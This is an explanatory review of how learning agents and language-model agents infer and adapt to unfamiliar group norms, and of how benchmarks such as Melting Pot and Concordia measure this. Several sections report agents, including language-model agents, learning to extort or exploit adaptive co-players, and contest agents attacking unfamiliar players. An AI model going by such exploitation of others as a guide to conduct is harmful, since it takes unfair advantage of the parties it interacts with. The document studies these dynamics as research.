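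Avoiding something is informative here when it goes against an agent's own interest. Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that the territory rule is in force. Agents pass up an apple in foreign territory 90% of the time if the rule is in force and 10% if it isn't. Seeing an agent pass up an apple there once raises the newcomer's estimate to 32%, seeing it twice raises it to 81%, and seeing it three times raises it to 97%. One agent passing up three apples has the same effect as three agents passing up one each, because the newcomer assumes that they share the same rules.

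Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error. Their agents could also pass norms on as new agents replaced old ones. But the method relies on a good model of what others would do without the norm. If the newcomer doesn't know that an agent dislikes apples, it may mistake that preference for a rule. The newcomer also can't learn a rule outside its list, and observing compliance alone doesn't show how a group punishes violations.

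The list of rules shows the agent in advance how norms can differ, so it has less to learn from diverse co-players. Training with them could still teach it which rules are common and how people behave when no rule applies.

### Language models as newcomers

Recent tests of language models come closer to the situation of a newcomer facing an unfamiliar norm. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and other public places with 50 arbitrary norms, such as how to queue or which door to use. A red cross appeared on anyone who broke the norm. After 200 steps of learning, the models had to complete new tasks using what they had concluded about the norm. The table shows how often they finished a task without a violation.

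| Model | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had more difficulty identifying the norm than following it. The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule unpunished, but revised this belief only after it was sanctioned itself.

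Models can also mistake personal habits for norms. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), members of a discussion group shared their reasoning with a newcomer only if its messages followed a hidden norm. Some members also had personal habits that the group didn't enforce. The newcomers used language models to infer the norm and edit their messages, but they copied these habits as well as the norm. Comparing accepted and rejected messages reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

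Copying everything is a sensible precaution if it has no drawback. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that took many words to copy, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers did not become more selective. With the strongest model, both their accuracy and their compliance with the norm fell by more than half.

A fixed habit can look like successful adaptation if it happens to match the norm. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) therefore tested six models in simulated group chats with opposing norms. On average, compliance was 99% when the norm called for informal address but only 64% when it called for formal address. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did adapt, in that they tended to commit fewer violations after their first one if they had seen more examples of the norm beforehand. The four open-weight models showed no clear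 relationship between examples seen and later violations.

Li and colleagues also tested whether practice with varied norms teaches a model to recognise new ones. They trained a small language model on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others of the same general kinds. Training it only to choose permitted actions raised its success rate from 0% to 2%. Also training it to judge other agents' actions raised the rate to 13.7%. But the model barely changed its beliefs in response to what others did, so practice with many norms had not taught it to learn by watching.

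## How adaptable agents can be exploited

An agent that recognises a group's norm and follows it can end up worse off than one that refuses to. In Bach or Stravinsky, player 2 gets 2 per round when both players choose S and 1 when both choose B. If player 1 always plays B, a flexible player 2 also plays B and earns 1 per round. That is more than the 0 it would get by playing S, but half of what it would earn if player 1 switched to S.

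### Stubborn or flexible

Suppose each player's developer can build one of two kinds of agent. A stubborn agent always chooses the concert it prefers. A flexible agent goes along with a stubborn co-player, and two flexible agents choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see. The table shows the payoffs per round, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 is stubborn | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
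| **Player 1 is stubborn** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This choice has the structure of the game of Chicken. Each player does best when it is stubborn and its co-player is flexible, second best when both are flexible, third best when only it is flexible, and worst when both are stubborn.

Flexible agents don't need the coin. They could instead choose at random until they match their co-player, and then stay with that concert. They would miss one round on average, whether the co-player is stubborn or flexible. In a ten-round episode, this lowers every nonzero payoff by about 10%, so the order of the payoffs stays the same.

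If player 2 is stubborn with probability *s*, player 1 earns 4(1 − s) by being stubborn and 3 − s by being flexible, so stubbornness is better when *s* is below one third. The same holds for player 2. If diverse training made more than two thirds of all agents flexible, a developer could gain by building a stubborn one. If a third of the agents on each side were stubborn, neither type would have an advantage, and in one pair in nine both agents would be stubborn and earn nothing.

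Simple learning algorithms have the same weakness. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) paired learners with a fixed strategy they called Bully, which always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff if the co-player best-responds. In Bach or Stravinsky, Bully would always play B as player 1 and S as player 2.

They tested it in a version of Chicken that pays both players 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 1.5. The learners kept a running estimate of what each action earned and chose the better one, except for the 10% of the time when they acted at random. After 25,000 rounds of learning, two learners without memory averaged about 2.45 each, because chance determined which one settled on cooperating while the other defected. Against Bully, the learner cooperated except when it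 was acting at random. Bully earned 3.375, which implies that the learner earned about 1.475.

A player in Chicken therefore gains by convincing its co-player that it will never adapt. Littman and Stone describe the contest between two clever players as a "meta-game of chicken", in which each tries to delay learning longer than the other.

They also tested a less one-sided strategy, Godfather. It picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, and plays its own half. Whenever the co-player doesn't play the other half, Godfather uses the next round to play the action that most limits the co-player's payoff. Godfather earned 2.948 with a learner that remembered its own last action, close to the 3 for mutual cooperation. But in Bach or Stravinsky, going to either concert together gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, so two Godfathers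 could pick different concerts and punish each other for refusing to switch.

### Switching norms before punishing

Stastny and colleagues designed an agent to avoid this kind of conflict. Their original agents each followed a single welfare function and could mistake another idea of fairness for defection. The new agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions, W, and works in three steps:

1. It picks a welfare function from the list, either at random or by preference, and plays the policy that maximises it.
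2. If the co-player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its list.
3. If the co-player's behaviour amounts to defection, the agent punishes it for a while, as the original agent did.

Stastny and colleagues call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow any norm on a list and the history of the game determines which one. Conditional policies are a broader class, since they can respond to co-players in any way.

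In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no welfare function in common. There were also large improvements in the bargaining Coin Game. The table shows how the worst pairing's score changed when one or both players accepted either welfare function.

| Player who originally maximised the sum | Player who originally penalised inequality | Score |
|---|---|---|
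| Inflexible | Inflexible | 0.12 |
| Inflexible | Flexible | 0.69 |
| Flexible | Inflexible | 0.91 |
| Flexible | Flexible | 0.91 |

One flexible player was enough to prevent most of the failure. However, the score measures only the joint outcome, not which player gave up its preferred option to reach agreement. In Bach or Stravinsky, a player 2 that always gives way to B helps the pair get a perfect score, but it earns half of what it would if both players chose S.

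A player who adds welfare functions to its list can end up worse off if its co-player is already flexible. In the earlier table, a stubborn player 2 facing a flexible player 1 gets 2 per round, but only 1.5 if it becomes flexible too. The paper argues that adding welfare functions can only improve the outcome for both players or leave it unchanged, which is right if the co-player would otherwise have refused to move. Flexibility also lowered scores in the Coin Game when there was no disagreement to resolve. Two players who both maximised the sum scored 0.82, but 0.69 when one of them was also open to the other welfare function.

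### The trade-off between robustness and exploitability

An agent that accepts both welfare functions will follow whichever one an inflexible co-player insists on. Stastny and colleagues conclude that an agent that can cooperate with more kinds of co-player is also easier to exploit.

The trade-off also appears between two flexible agents if each favours its own norm when drawing from the list. Suppose both draw again each round until they choose the same concert.

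| Player 1's chance of drawing B | Player 2's chance of drawing B | Average number of missed rounds | Player 1's payoff once they agree | Player 2's payoff once they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 4.6 | 3 | 1.5 |

If only player 1 favours its own concert, it gains 0.8 per round and leaves player 2 worse off, and the two agree as quickly as before. If both players favour their own concerts, neither gets a better deal, and they waste more than four rounds before agreeing instead of one.

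Better design can't remove the trade-off between adapting to co-players and being exploited by them. In Bach or Stravinsky, for both players choosing S to be an equilibrium, player 2 must respond to B in a way that leaves player 1 with no more than 2 per round. If player 2 instead makes the best of the situation and switches to B, player 1 can earn 4 by insisting on B, so S is no longer an equilibrium. A policy that reaches a good agreement with every kind of co-player therefore rewards some of them for insisting on the outcome they prefer. Stastny and colleagues point out that this remains true when the players can send each other messages.

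The agent's list of welfare functions limits how far others can push it. If the list contains only functions that an impartial observer could defend, a stubborn co-player can insist on the one that favours it most but can't take everything. In the running example, player 2 loses at most 1 per round compared with its preferred outcome.

It's less clear how an agent would acquire such a list through training. In these experiments, the researchers wrote both the list and the procedure for switching, and every agent knew its co-player's rewards. An agent trained with diverse co-players has to learn from experience which demands to accept. If its training pool contains only fixed co-players, going along with a stubborn one is always the best response, because nothing the agent does can change how the co-player behaves.

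### How to extort an agent that adapts

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* demonstrates this weakness directly and shows how training can turn it into cooperation. Its experiment, partly described earlier, uses a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1.

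A learner plays half of its episodes with another learner and half with a fixed strategy, which cooperates with random probabilities that depend only on the previous round. The learners are not told who their co-players are, so they have to infer it from the moves. Their networks take in the whole history of the episode.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* used two learning algorithms, to check that the results didn't depend on the details of one. The first, A2C, is a standard method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The second, Predictive Policy Improvement, has the following steps:

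1. Train a network to predict the next action, observation and reward in 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.
2. Before each move, use the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each possible action.
3. Start from the network's prediction of its own move, and shift probability towards the action with the higher simulated reward.
4. Collect the resulting games, retrain the network on all the data so far, and repeat.

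With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other. The researchers then separated the process into stages to find out why.

An agent was first trained with only the fixed strategies. It learned to adapt in context, meaning during an episode and without any change to its weights.

The researchers then froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation the adaptive agent's best option while keeping most of the benefit for itself.

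A simple strategy shows how extortion works. Suppose the extortioner cooperates 60% of the time after its co-player cooperates and never after its co-player defects. Once the game is under way, the average payoffs per round are:

| Co-player's policy | Co-player earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 0.2 | 1.4 |

An agent that looks for the best response will cooperate, because earning 0.2 per round is better than earning 0. The extortioner then earns more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. A stubborn agent that refused the unequal deal would lose 0.2 per round, but the extortioner would lose 1.4 and have a good reason to offer better terms.

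The agents had to discover their own ways to extort. With Predictive Policy Improvement, the extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than it would have earned under full mutual cooperation but more than its co-player. With A2C, it earned about 1.25, but this may not reflect extortion alone, because the agent seems to have found a complicated strategy that exploited the particular weaknesses of its frozen co-player.

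**Extorting each other.** Finally, the researchers took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them together. Two copies of the simple extortioner above would soon stop cooperating and earn about 0. Either could earn 0.2 by always cooperating while the other kept extorting, so each one's extortion rewards the other for cooperating more. Something similar happened in the experiment. The agents drew each other into cooperating more during an episode, and the weight updates then reinforced this.

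The outcome was stable with Predictive Policy Improvement. With A2C, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

When agents train with a mixed pool of fixed strategies and other learners, the fixed strategies keep them adaptive, which leaves them open to extortion by the other learners. The learners end up cooperating with each other, but they aren't generous to everyone. Partway through training, they opened their episodes by trying to extort their co-players, and they defected heavily once they had recognised a fixed strategy that didn't reward cooperation.

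### What happens without diversity or without uncertainty

The experiment included two changes to the training, which each removed one part of this process.

| Training | Result between learners |
|---|---|
| Learners and random fixed strategies, without labels | Cooperation |
| The same co-players, with labels | Mutual defection |
| Learners only | Mutual defection |

In the version with labels, an agent knew from the start whether its co-player was a learner or a fixed strategy, and it was given each fixed strategy's probabilities of cooperating. It didn't need to infer anything from its co-player's behaviour, so other learners had less opportunity to influence it through their moves. Without the fixed strategies, the agents had no reason to learn how to adapt.

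The version with labels had co-players as diverse as those in the main experiment. But as in Baker's experiments, diversity led to cooperation only when agents had to learn about their co-players by watching them.

The comparison without fixed strategies is slightly harder to interpret for Predictive Policy Improvement because the researchers also replaced the games in its initial training data with random moves. A2C, which has no such data, also ended in defection.

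An earlier method needed two kinds of learner to produce this effect. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on histories that spanned many episodes. Some of their co-players were "naive" learners, which considered only the current episode when choosing a move and updated their weights between episodes. The long histories let agents see how their behaviour changed what a naive learner did next, and so learn to influence it. Agents moved away from constant defection by extorting naive learners, and came to cooperate when they met others with the same ability. In the newer experiment, adaptation within an episode replaces the naive learner's weight updates, so the same agent can both adapt and extort.

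Language models can also learn to extort. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), researchers trained language-model agents to influence co-players that were still learning. The agents exploited their co-players in three repeated games, whatever policies the co-players started with. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they had to encourage cooperation for longer before exploiting a co-player that was inclined to defect.

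### When the players want different agreements

These results don't show that diverse training can resolve a clash of norms. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the experiment has one obvious cooperative outcome, which pays both players 1, so two agents that push each other to cooperate more are pushing towards the same result. In Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 would push towards B and player 2 towards S.

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) shows that many algorithms for influencing other learners approximate a Stackelberg strategy, which is the best strategy against a co-player who will respond optimally to it. The Bully strategy is a simple example. If both players use such a strategy, each expects the other to adapt.

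Playing the Stackelberg strategy works well in Stag Hunt, because both players prefer the same equilibrium. In Chicken, the Stackelberg strategy is to drive straight, and when both players do so, they crash. Two agents that used an existing algorithm of this kind failed in this way when they played Chicken together. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1's Stackelberg strategy is B and player 2's is S, so both would earn 0.

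The analysis leaves out some algorithms designed to avoid the problem and agents that learn to extort in context, so it doesn't prove that the mixed training pool would fail in a bargaining problem. But success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence that the pool would work there.

*The Danger Of Arrogance* also proposes a remedy that lets an agent learn when to be stubborn. Before each episode, the agent chooses one of three goals:

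- maximise its own reward
- maximise the smaller of the two players' rewards
- minimise the difference between their rewards.

The agent chooses one of three goals, then plays the episode with an algorithm that pursues this goal and assumes the co-player will respond selfishly. Afterwards, the agent records its final reward, both players start again from scratch, and goals that led to higher rewards become more likely to be chosen. In Chicken, the agent learned to pursue its own reward against a simple learner, which gave way. When it played with another agent of the same kind, both learned to pursue a mixture of the other two goals and avoided the crash.

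Becoming less selfish benefited the agents themselves. In another game from the paper, two players who tried to maximise their own reward lost 30 each. A player who switched to either of the other goals did better whatever its co-player's goal, and if both switched, neither lost anything.

No single goal works in every game, however. Maximising the smaller of the two players' rewards helps in Chicken but not in the ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky, where the payoffs are (3,2) and (2,3), because the smaller reward is 2 at either concert. The method also needs many episodes with the same kind of co-player, each from a fresh start, whereas a newcomer to a group may have only one chance to make an impression.

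### Testing whether a partner will switch

Even in a single episode, an agent can find out whether its partner is flexible before giving way, as the ConventionPlay agents described earlier did. Sriraman and colleagues argue that the usual training pools turn agents into followers because every partner in them sticks to one convention.

Their method adds partners whose flexibility is limited:

1. Train 30 or 40 partners in self-play from different random seeds.
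2. Record how well each pair does together, and use the scores to sort the partners into conventions. Partners belong to the same convention if they do well and badly with the same others.
3. Choose random subsets of the conventions, each with at least two but never all of them. For each subset, train a new partner as a best response to agents that follow those conventions.
4. Train the final agent with both the original partners and the flexible ones.

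The final agent doesn't know which conventions a partner can follow, and this varies between partners, so it has to try something and watch how the partner reacts. If every flexible partner could follow all the conventions, the agent could always insist on the most valuable one.

The tests used the three tasks described earlier. The researchers report that when some conventions were worth more than others, ConventionPlay earned 10% to 50% more than other methods if the partners were adaptive and up to 5% less if they were fixed. When all conventions were equally valuable, persuading a partner to switch had no benefit, and the method did about as well as the best alternatives.

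The next table compares it with Fictitious Co-Play in versions where every convention had a different value. Each figure is an average of the agents' returns, measured as percentages of the best possible return with each partner. The researchers trained one set of adaptive partners and wrote the rules for another by hand.

| Task | Method | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-written adaptive partners |
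|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fictitious Co-Play | 95.3 | 39.3 | 49.1 |
| | ConventionPlay | 86.0 | 81.1 | 51.0 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fictitious Co-Play | 87.4 | 74.8 | 62.9 |
| | ConventionPlay | 96.7 | 91.3 | 77.7 |
| Building an object | Fictitious Co-Play | 53.4 | 18.2 | 28.4 |
| | ConventionPlay | 62.9 | 67.4 | 68.1 |

In the matching task, ConventionPlay lost nine percentage points with fixed partners, more than the researchers' summary suggests. The summary refers to average returns, to which partners with valuable conventions contribute most. The percentages in the table, however, weight all partners equally, including those that stick to a poor convention. The agent has the most reason to test these partners, but testing them achieves nothing because they never switch.

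ConventionPlay had almost no advantage with the hand-written partners in the matching task. Each partner repeated one action until the agent played the single alternative it would accept, and the agent had to guess that alternative with eight actions to choose from. The method is more useful when a partner's behaviour gives some indication of what else it can do.

The researchers also varied how long partners stayed flexible, letting trained partners adapt for a limited number of steps and then making them repeat their last action. ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the leading methods when partners committed early, but gained an advantage that grew the longer partners kept adapting. Adding flexible partners to the training pool improved results up to a moderate number, after which more made little difference.

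### Persuasion when rewards differ

When interests conflict, an agent with this skill may steer others towards the norm it prefers. In Bach or Stravinsky, we can calculate who gains and who loses.

Suppose player 2 has been playing S and ten rounds remain. Player 1 can play S immediately, or it can test player 2 by playing B twice. If player 2 switches to B after the first round in which their choices differ, player 1 stays with B. Otherwise, player 1 plays S from the third round.

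| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 follows immediately | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Player 1 tests, and player 2 switches | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Player 1 tests, and player 2 does not switch | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The test raises the players' combined reward on average when player 2 has more than a 62% chance of switching. If player 1 cares only about its own reward, it will run the test when the chance is above 20%. Between 20% and 62%, player 1 gains on average but the players' combined reward falls. Player 2 is worse off whenever player 1 runs the test, and it loses most if it is flexible.

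Player 2 can protect itself by waiting longer. If it switches only after three missed rounds, player 1's test fails, and player 2 earns 16 instead of 9. But with a player who really will play B forever, waiting earns player 2 only 7 instead of 9. Waiting is therefore better if more than two in nine of the players who open with B are only testing. How long an agent learns to wait depends on the co-players it meets in training, and if they are all fixed partners, it has no reason to wait at all.

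## Measuring the benefit

A test of the benefit of diverse training has to use co-players that the agent never trained with. Median return inside the training population doesn't measure how well an agent copes with unfamiliar norms, because every co-player there is familiar. Expected action variation doesn't either, because it measures only how varied a population is. Whether diverse training appears to help also depends on the test. For example, a two-round test can't distinguish an agent that waits three rounds before giving way from one that never gives way.

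### The cross-play matrix

Suppose a developer trains three pairs of agents separately in Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (4,1) for B and (2,2) for S. Runs 1 and 2 settle on B, and run 3 settles on S. The developer then pairs each run's player 1 with each run's player 2. The table shows both players' payoffs per round.

| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
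| **Player 1 from run 1** | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 from run 2** | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 from run 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Player 1 averages 3.33 on the diagonal of the matrix and 1.33 in the other six cells, so it loses 2 points per round when playing with strangers. It does perfectly well with some strangers and earns nothing with others, which suggests a clash of conventions. If it had earned 1.33 in all six cells, the average would be the same, but the likely cause would be general clumsiness with strangers.

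The next table adds two agents that trained with varied co-players and now play ten-round episodes as player 1. One always plays B, and the other plays B first and then copies its co-player's last choice.

| Player 1 | With run 1 | With run 2 | With run 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Opens with B, then copies | 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 3.27 | 1.8 |
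| Best response to each | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 | 2 |

The agent that always plays B averages 2.67, twice the earlier cross-play average of 1.33, but this difference isn't evidence that diverse training helped. The agent behaves exactly like player 1 from runs 1 and 2, which would also average 2.67 with these three partners. The earlier average is lower because it leaves out each agent's own training partner and includes player 1 from run 3, which scores zero with unfamiliar partners. The lowest score distinguishes the two policies much better than the average does.

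Cross-play scores can also be perfect when agents haven't learned to adapt. If a training method led every run to B, its agents would coordinate with each other but earn nothing with a group that plays S. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) therefore reports a separate score for "held-out" cross-play, which pairs agents with partners from other training methods.

Test partners can be new to an agent and still resemble the partners it trained with. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play Overcooked with two kinds of simulated human. Some imitated recorded players, and others planned their moves with human-like limitations. The researchers then tested the agents with ten new partners of each kind. Agents trained with both kinds scored clearly higher than agents trained only with imitators, but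 the two groups did about equally well on a set of hand-designed tests. Knott and colleagues suggest that the agents trained with both kinds scored higher with the new partners because those partners were the same kind of mixture.

### The Melting Pot protocol

A matrix of pairs can't show how an agent copes as a newcomer among many, or how a group copes with a newcomer. Melting Pot, the test suite that several of the earlier studies used, covers both situations. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, motivate it with a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The protocol has four steps:

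1. Researchers train a focal population in a "substrate", which consists of the map, the objects and the rules. They can use the substrate as much as they like and train in any way they choose.
2. For the test, they keep the substrate but fill some of the players' places from a background population that the focal agents have never met.
3. Focal agents fill the remaining places. If they outnumber the background players, they are residents receiving unfamiliar visitors. If the background players outnumber them, the focal agents are the visitors.
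4. The score is the average return of the focal agents. The background players' returns don't count.

With *m* focal agents, the score is

(1/m) · Σ E[ Rᵢ ]

where the sum runs over the focal agents only and Rᵢ is agent *i*'s total reward. The agents' weights stay fixed during the test, but an agent with a memory can still adapt in context.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expands the benchmark to more than 50 substrates and 250 test scenarios. Two of the scenarios come close to directly testing whether an agent follows a group's convention. In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry game with 16 players, four focal agents that prefer red berries visit a group of twelve that plants green in one scenario and red in the other. An agent that always plants red fits in with the red group but works against the green one. An agent that recognises conventions should plant different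 colours in the two scenarios, so the scores are more informative separately than as an average.

The protocol revealed weaknesses that were not visible in training scores. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the group's average reward and others to maximise their own. With two of the learning algorithms, both kinds had similar self-play scores in Bach or Stravinsky and Stag Hunt. With unfamiliar co-players, the scores of the agents trained on the group's reward fell closer to that of an agent that acts at random. These agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

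A high score doesn't always show that an agent is following a norm. Among players that cooperate unconditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector earns the highest return. An agent can even score well by doing almost nothing. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent background players, while the trained agents interfered with them.

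Leibo and colleagues therefore propose the background players' average return as a second measure. It was usually higher when the visitors had trained on the group's reward. In Chicken, such visitors greatly increased this average but made the background players' returns slightly less equal, probably because only some of them found a generous visitor to exploit.

### How scaling can change a ranking

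Returns in different scenarios are hard to average, because a berry and a soup may be worth different numbers of points. Melting Pot converts each return to a score:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The return of a random agent usually sets the lower limit, and the return of an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario sets the upper one. If another agent does worse than the random agent or better than the exploiter, its return becomes the new limit, so the agents under comparison can affect each other's scores.

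Suppose agents X and Y play two scenarios in which the random agent earns 0 and the exploiter earns 10.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's return | 8 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Y's return | 5 | 4 | 0.45 |

X is ahead. Suppose the researchers add agent Z, which earns −30 in the first scenario and 3 in the second. This widens the range in the first scenario from 10 to 40 points and changes the scores.

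| | Scenario 1 score | Scenario 2 score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Y | 0.875 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Y is now ahead of X, although neither has changed its behaviour. Z's very poor result has shrunk X's advantage in the first scenario from 0.3 to 0.075 but left Y's advantage in the second unchanged. The order within a single scenario never changes, so the overall ranking can reverse only when researchers average over several scenarios.

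A wide range of this kind occurred in the Coins game, where the random agent's return was a large negative number, so every trained agent had a high score. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

Feng and colleagues' comparison of six training methods can have the same problem, because the best and worst of the six set the scale in each scenario. Using fixed reference agents prevents one method from affecting another's score, but some arbitrariness remains. A gain of 2 points still counts ten times as much where the reference agents are 2 points apart as where they are 20 points apart.

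### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 public contest that applied the protocol to agents from many developers. The contest used four substrates: Allelopathic Harvest, Clean Up, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls and can break into each other's rooms. The organisers provided 22 practice scenarios and held back 51 others for the final evaluation. They scaled returns to published reference results, so an entry could score above 1 by beating the best earlier agent.

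Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight scored above 1. Teams already had some information about the 51 scenarios, because they had spent ten days adjusting their agents to scores on a sample of 12. The scenarios were also more similar to the practice ones than the organisers had expected.

The winning entry's developers wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training an agent, and improved the rules by watching how they performed. In Territory: Rooms, the winner's agents began each episode by turning and firing in a fixed sequence. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a background player and attacked it when they could reach it. The sequence is a secret handshake of the kind that Sarkar and colleagues tried to train their cooking agents not to use.

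In Allelopathic Harvest, the team submitted one version that always planted red and another that always planted green. The agents ate ripe berries when they could, and the red version zapped green players that came within range. As a visitor to a group that planted green, the red version would have kept planting red and punished the majority for following the group's convention.

The winning policy was conditional, but much of its behaviour depended on whether a player belonged to its own team. In the berry game, its choice of colour didn't depend on the group. Another leading team similarly planned for its agents to recognise each other by turning themselves blue, but the plan failed because of a mix-up between red and blue in the team's software.

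Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones. In one episode, two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory peacefully. This problem was worse among hand-coded entries than among those that used reinforcement learning. The top two teams ranked highest because of excellent results in a few substrates, and they did badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked the teams separately in each substrate and used several measures of welfare.

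### A reanalysis by ability

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the contest results to estimate what each entry was good at. The organisers had labelled every scenario with the social demands it made on the focal agents, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels, dropping duplicates and any label whose scenarios did not tend to have lower scores. They then fitted a separate model to each entry.

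In this model, the expected score in a scenario is a product of seven numbers, one per demand:

expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

If the scenario makes demand *j*, λⱼ is the entry's ability to meet it, a number between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, λⱼ is the entry's base chance, which is the same for all demands. Because the λⱼ values are multiplied together, an entry that fails to meet one demand can't make up for it by meeting another especially well.

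Suppose agent A has a base chance of 0.9 and a convention-following ability of 0.4, while agent B has a base chance of 0.95 and a convention-following ability of 0.2. One scenario in five requires convention-following, and no scenario requires any other ability.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No demand (four scenarios in five) | 0.9⁷ = 0.48 | 0.95⁷ = 0.70 |
| Convention-following (one in five) | 0.9⁶ × 0.4 = 0.21 | 0.95⁶ × 0.2 = 0.15 |
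| Average | 0.43 | 0.59 |

B does much better overall, although A does better whenever there is a convention to follow. A would come out ahead only if more than 77% of the scenarios required following a convention. The small difference in base chance has a large effect because the model multiplies the base chance by itself six or seven times.

The contest results were similar. Entries with higher scores tended to have higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and reciprocating. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward these abilities.

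Each ability estimate is relative to the entry's general level of play. The next table compares the winning team's best entry with a lower-scoring entry from team 4. The first three rows are published estimates, and the last three follow from the formula.

| | Winning team's best entry | Team 4's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Convention-following | 0.570 | 0.700 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.820 |
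| Expected score with no demand | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Expected score if only convention-following is demanded | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected score if only reciprocity is demanded | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Team 4's entry and the winner have the same expected score when a convention matters. The winner's estimated ability to follow conventions is much lower because its score starts higher and drops further. The difference in reciprocity is real, since team 4's entry is expected to score much more than the winner when reciprocity matters.

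It's also uncertain whether the model measures social abilities at all. It doesn't account for which substrate a scenario uses, so an entry with poor rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma could appear to lack reciprocity. The contest organisers had already found that the winner was among the weakest entries in that substrate. The labels "teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to exactly the same scenarios, so the data can't separate an agent's response to sanctions from its ability to teach. The labels also predicted scores poorly for several of the entries examined, and Tešić and colleagues compared abilities only where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation.

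### Language-model agents in Concordia

The next contest applied the protocol to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 25 teams that competed in 2024. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a game-master program describes events and decides what happens when the agents act. All the agents used the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, which could give an agent a memory or a procedure for making decisions.

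There were five kinds of situation:

- friends choosing a pub when each prefers a different one
- merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating a defensive alliance
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

As in Melting Pot, the agents were residents in some scenarios and visitors in others. The organisers tested them in 14 new scenarios, then had the best entries play each other. They scaled each score between the lowest and highest results theoretically possible in that scenario, so no agent's result could change another's score.

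The average score was 0.426, and only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled the scenarios with the skills they expected them to require. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring agents to follow conventions, persuade, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. This is better evidence than the reanalysis of Melting Pot because the labels were written in advance, whereas Tešić and colleagues chose theirs partly because they were associated with low scores.

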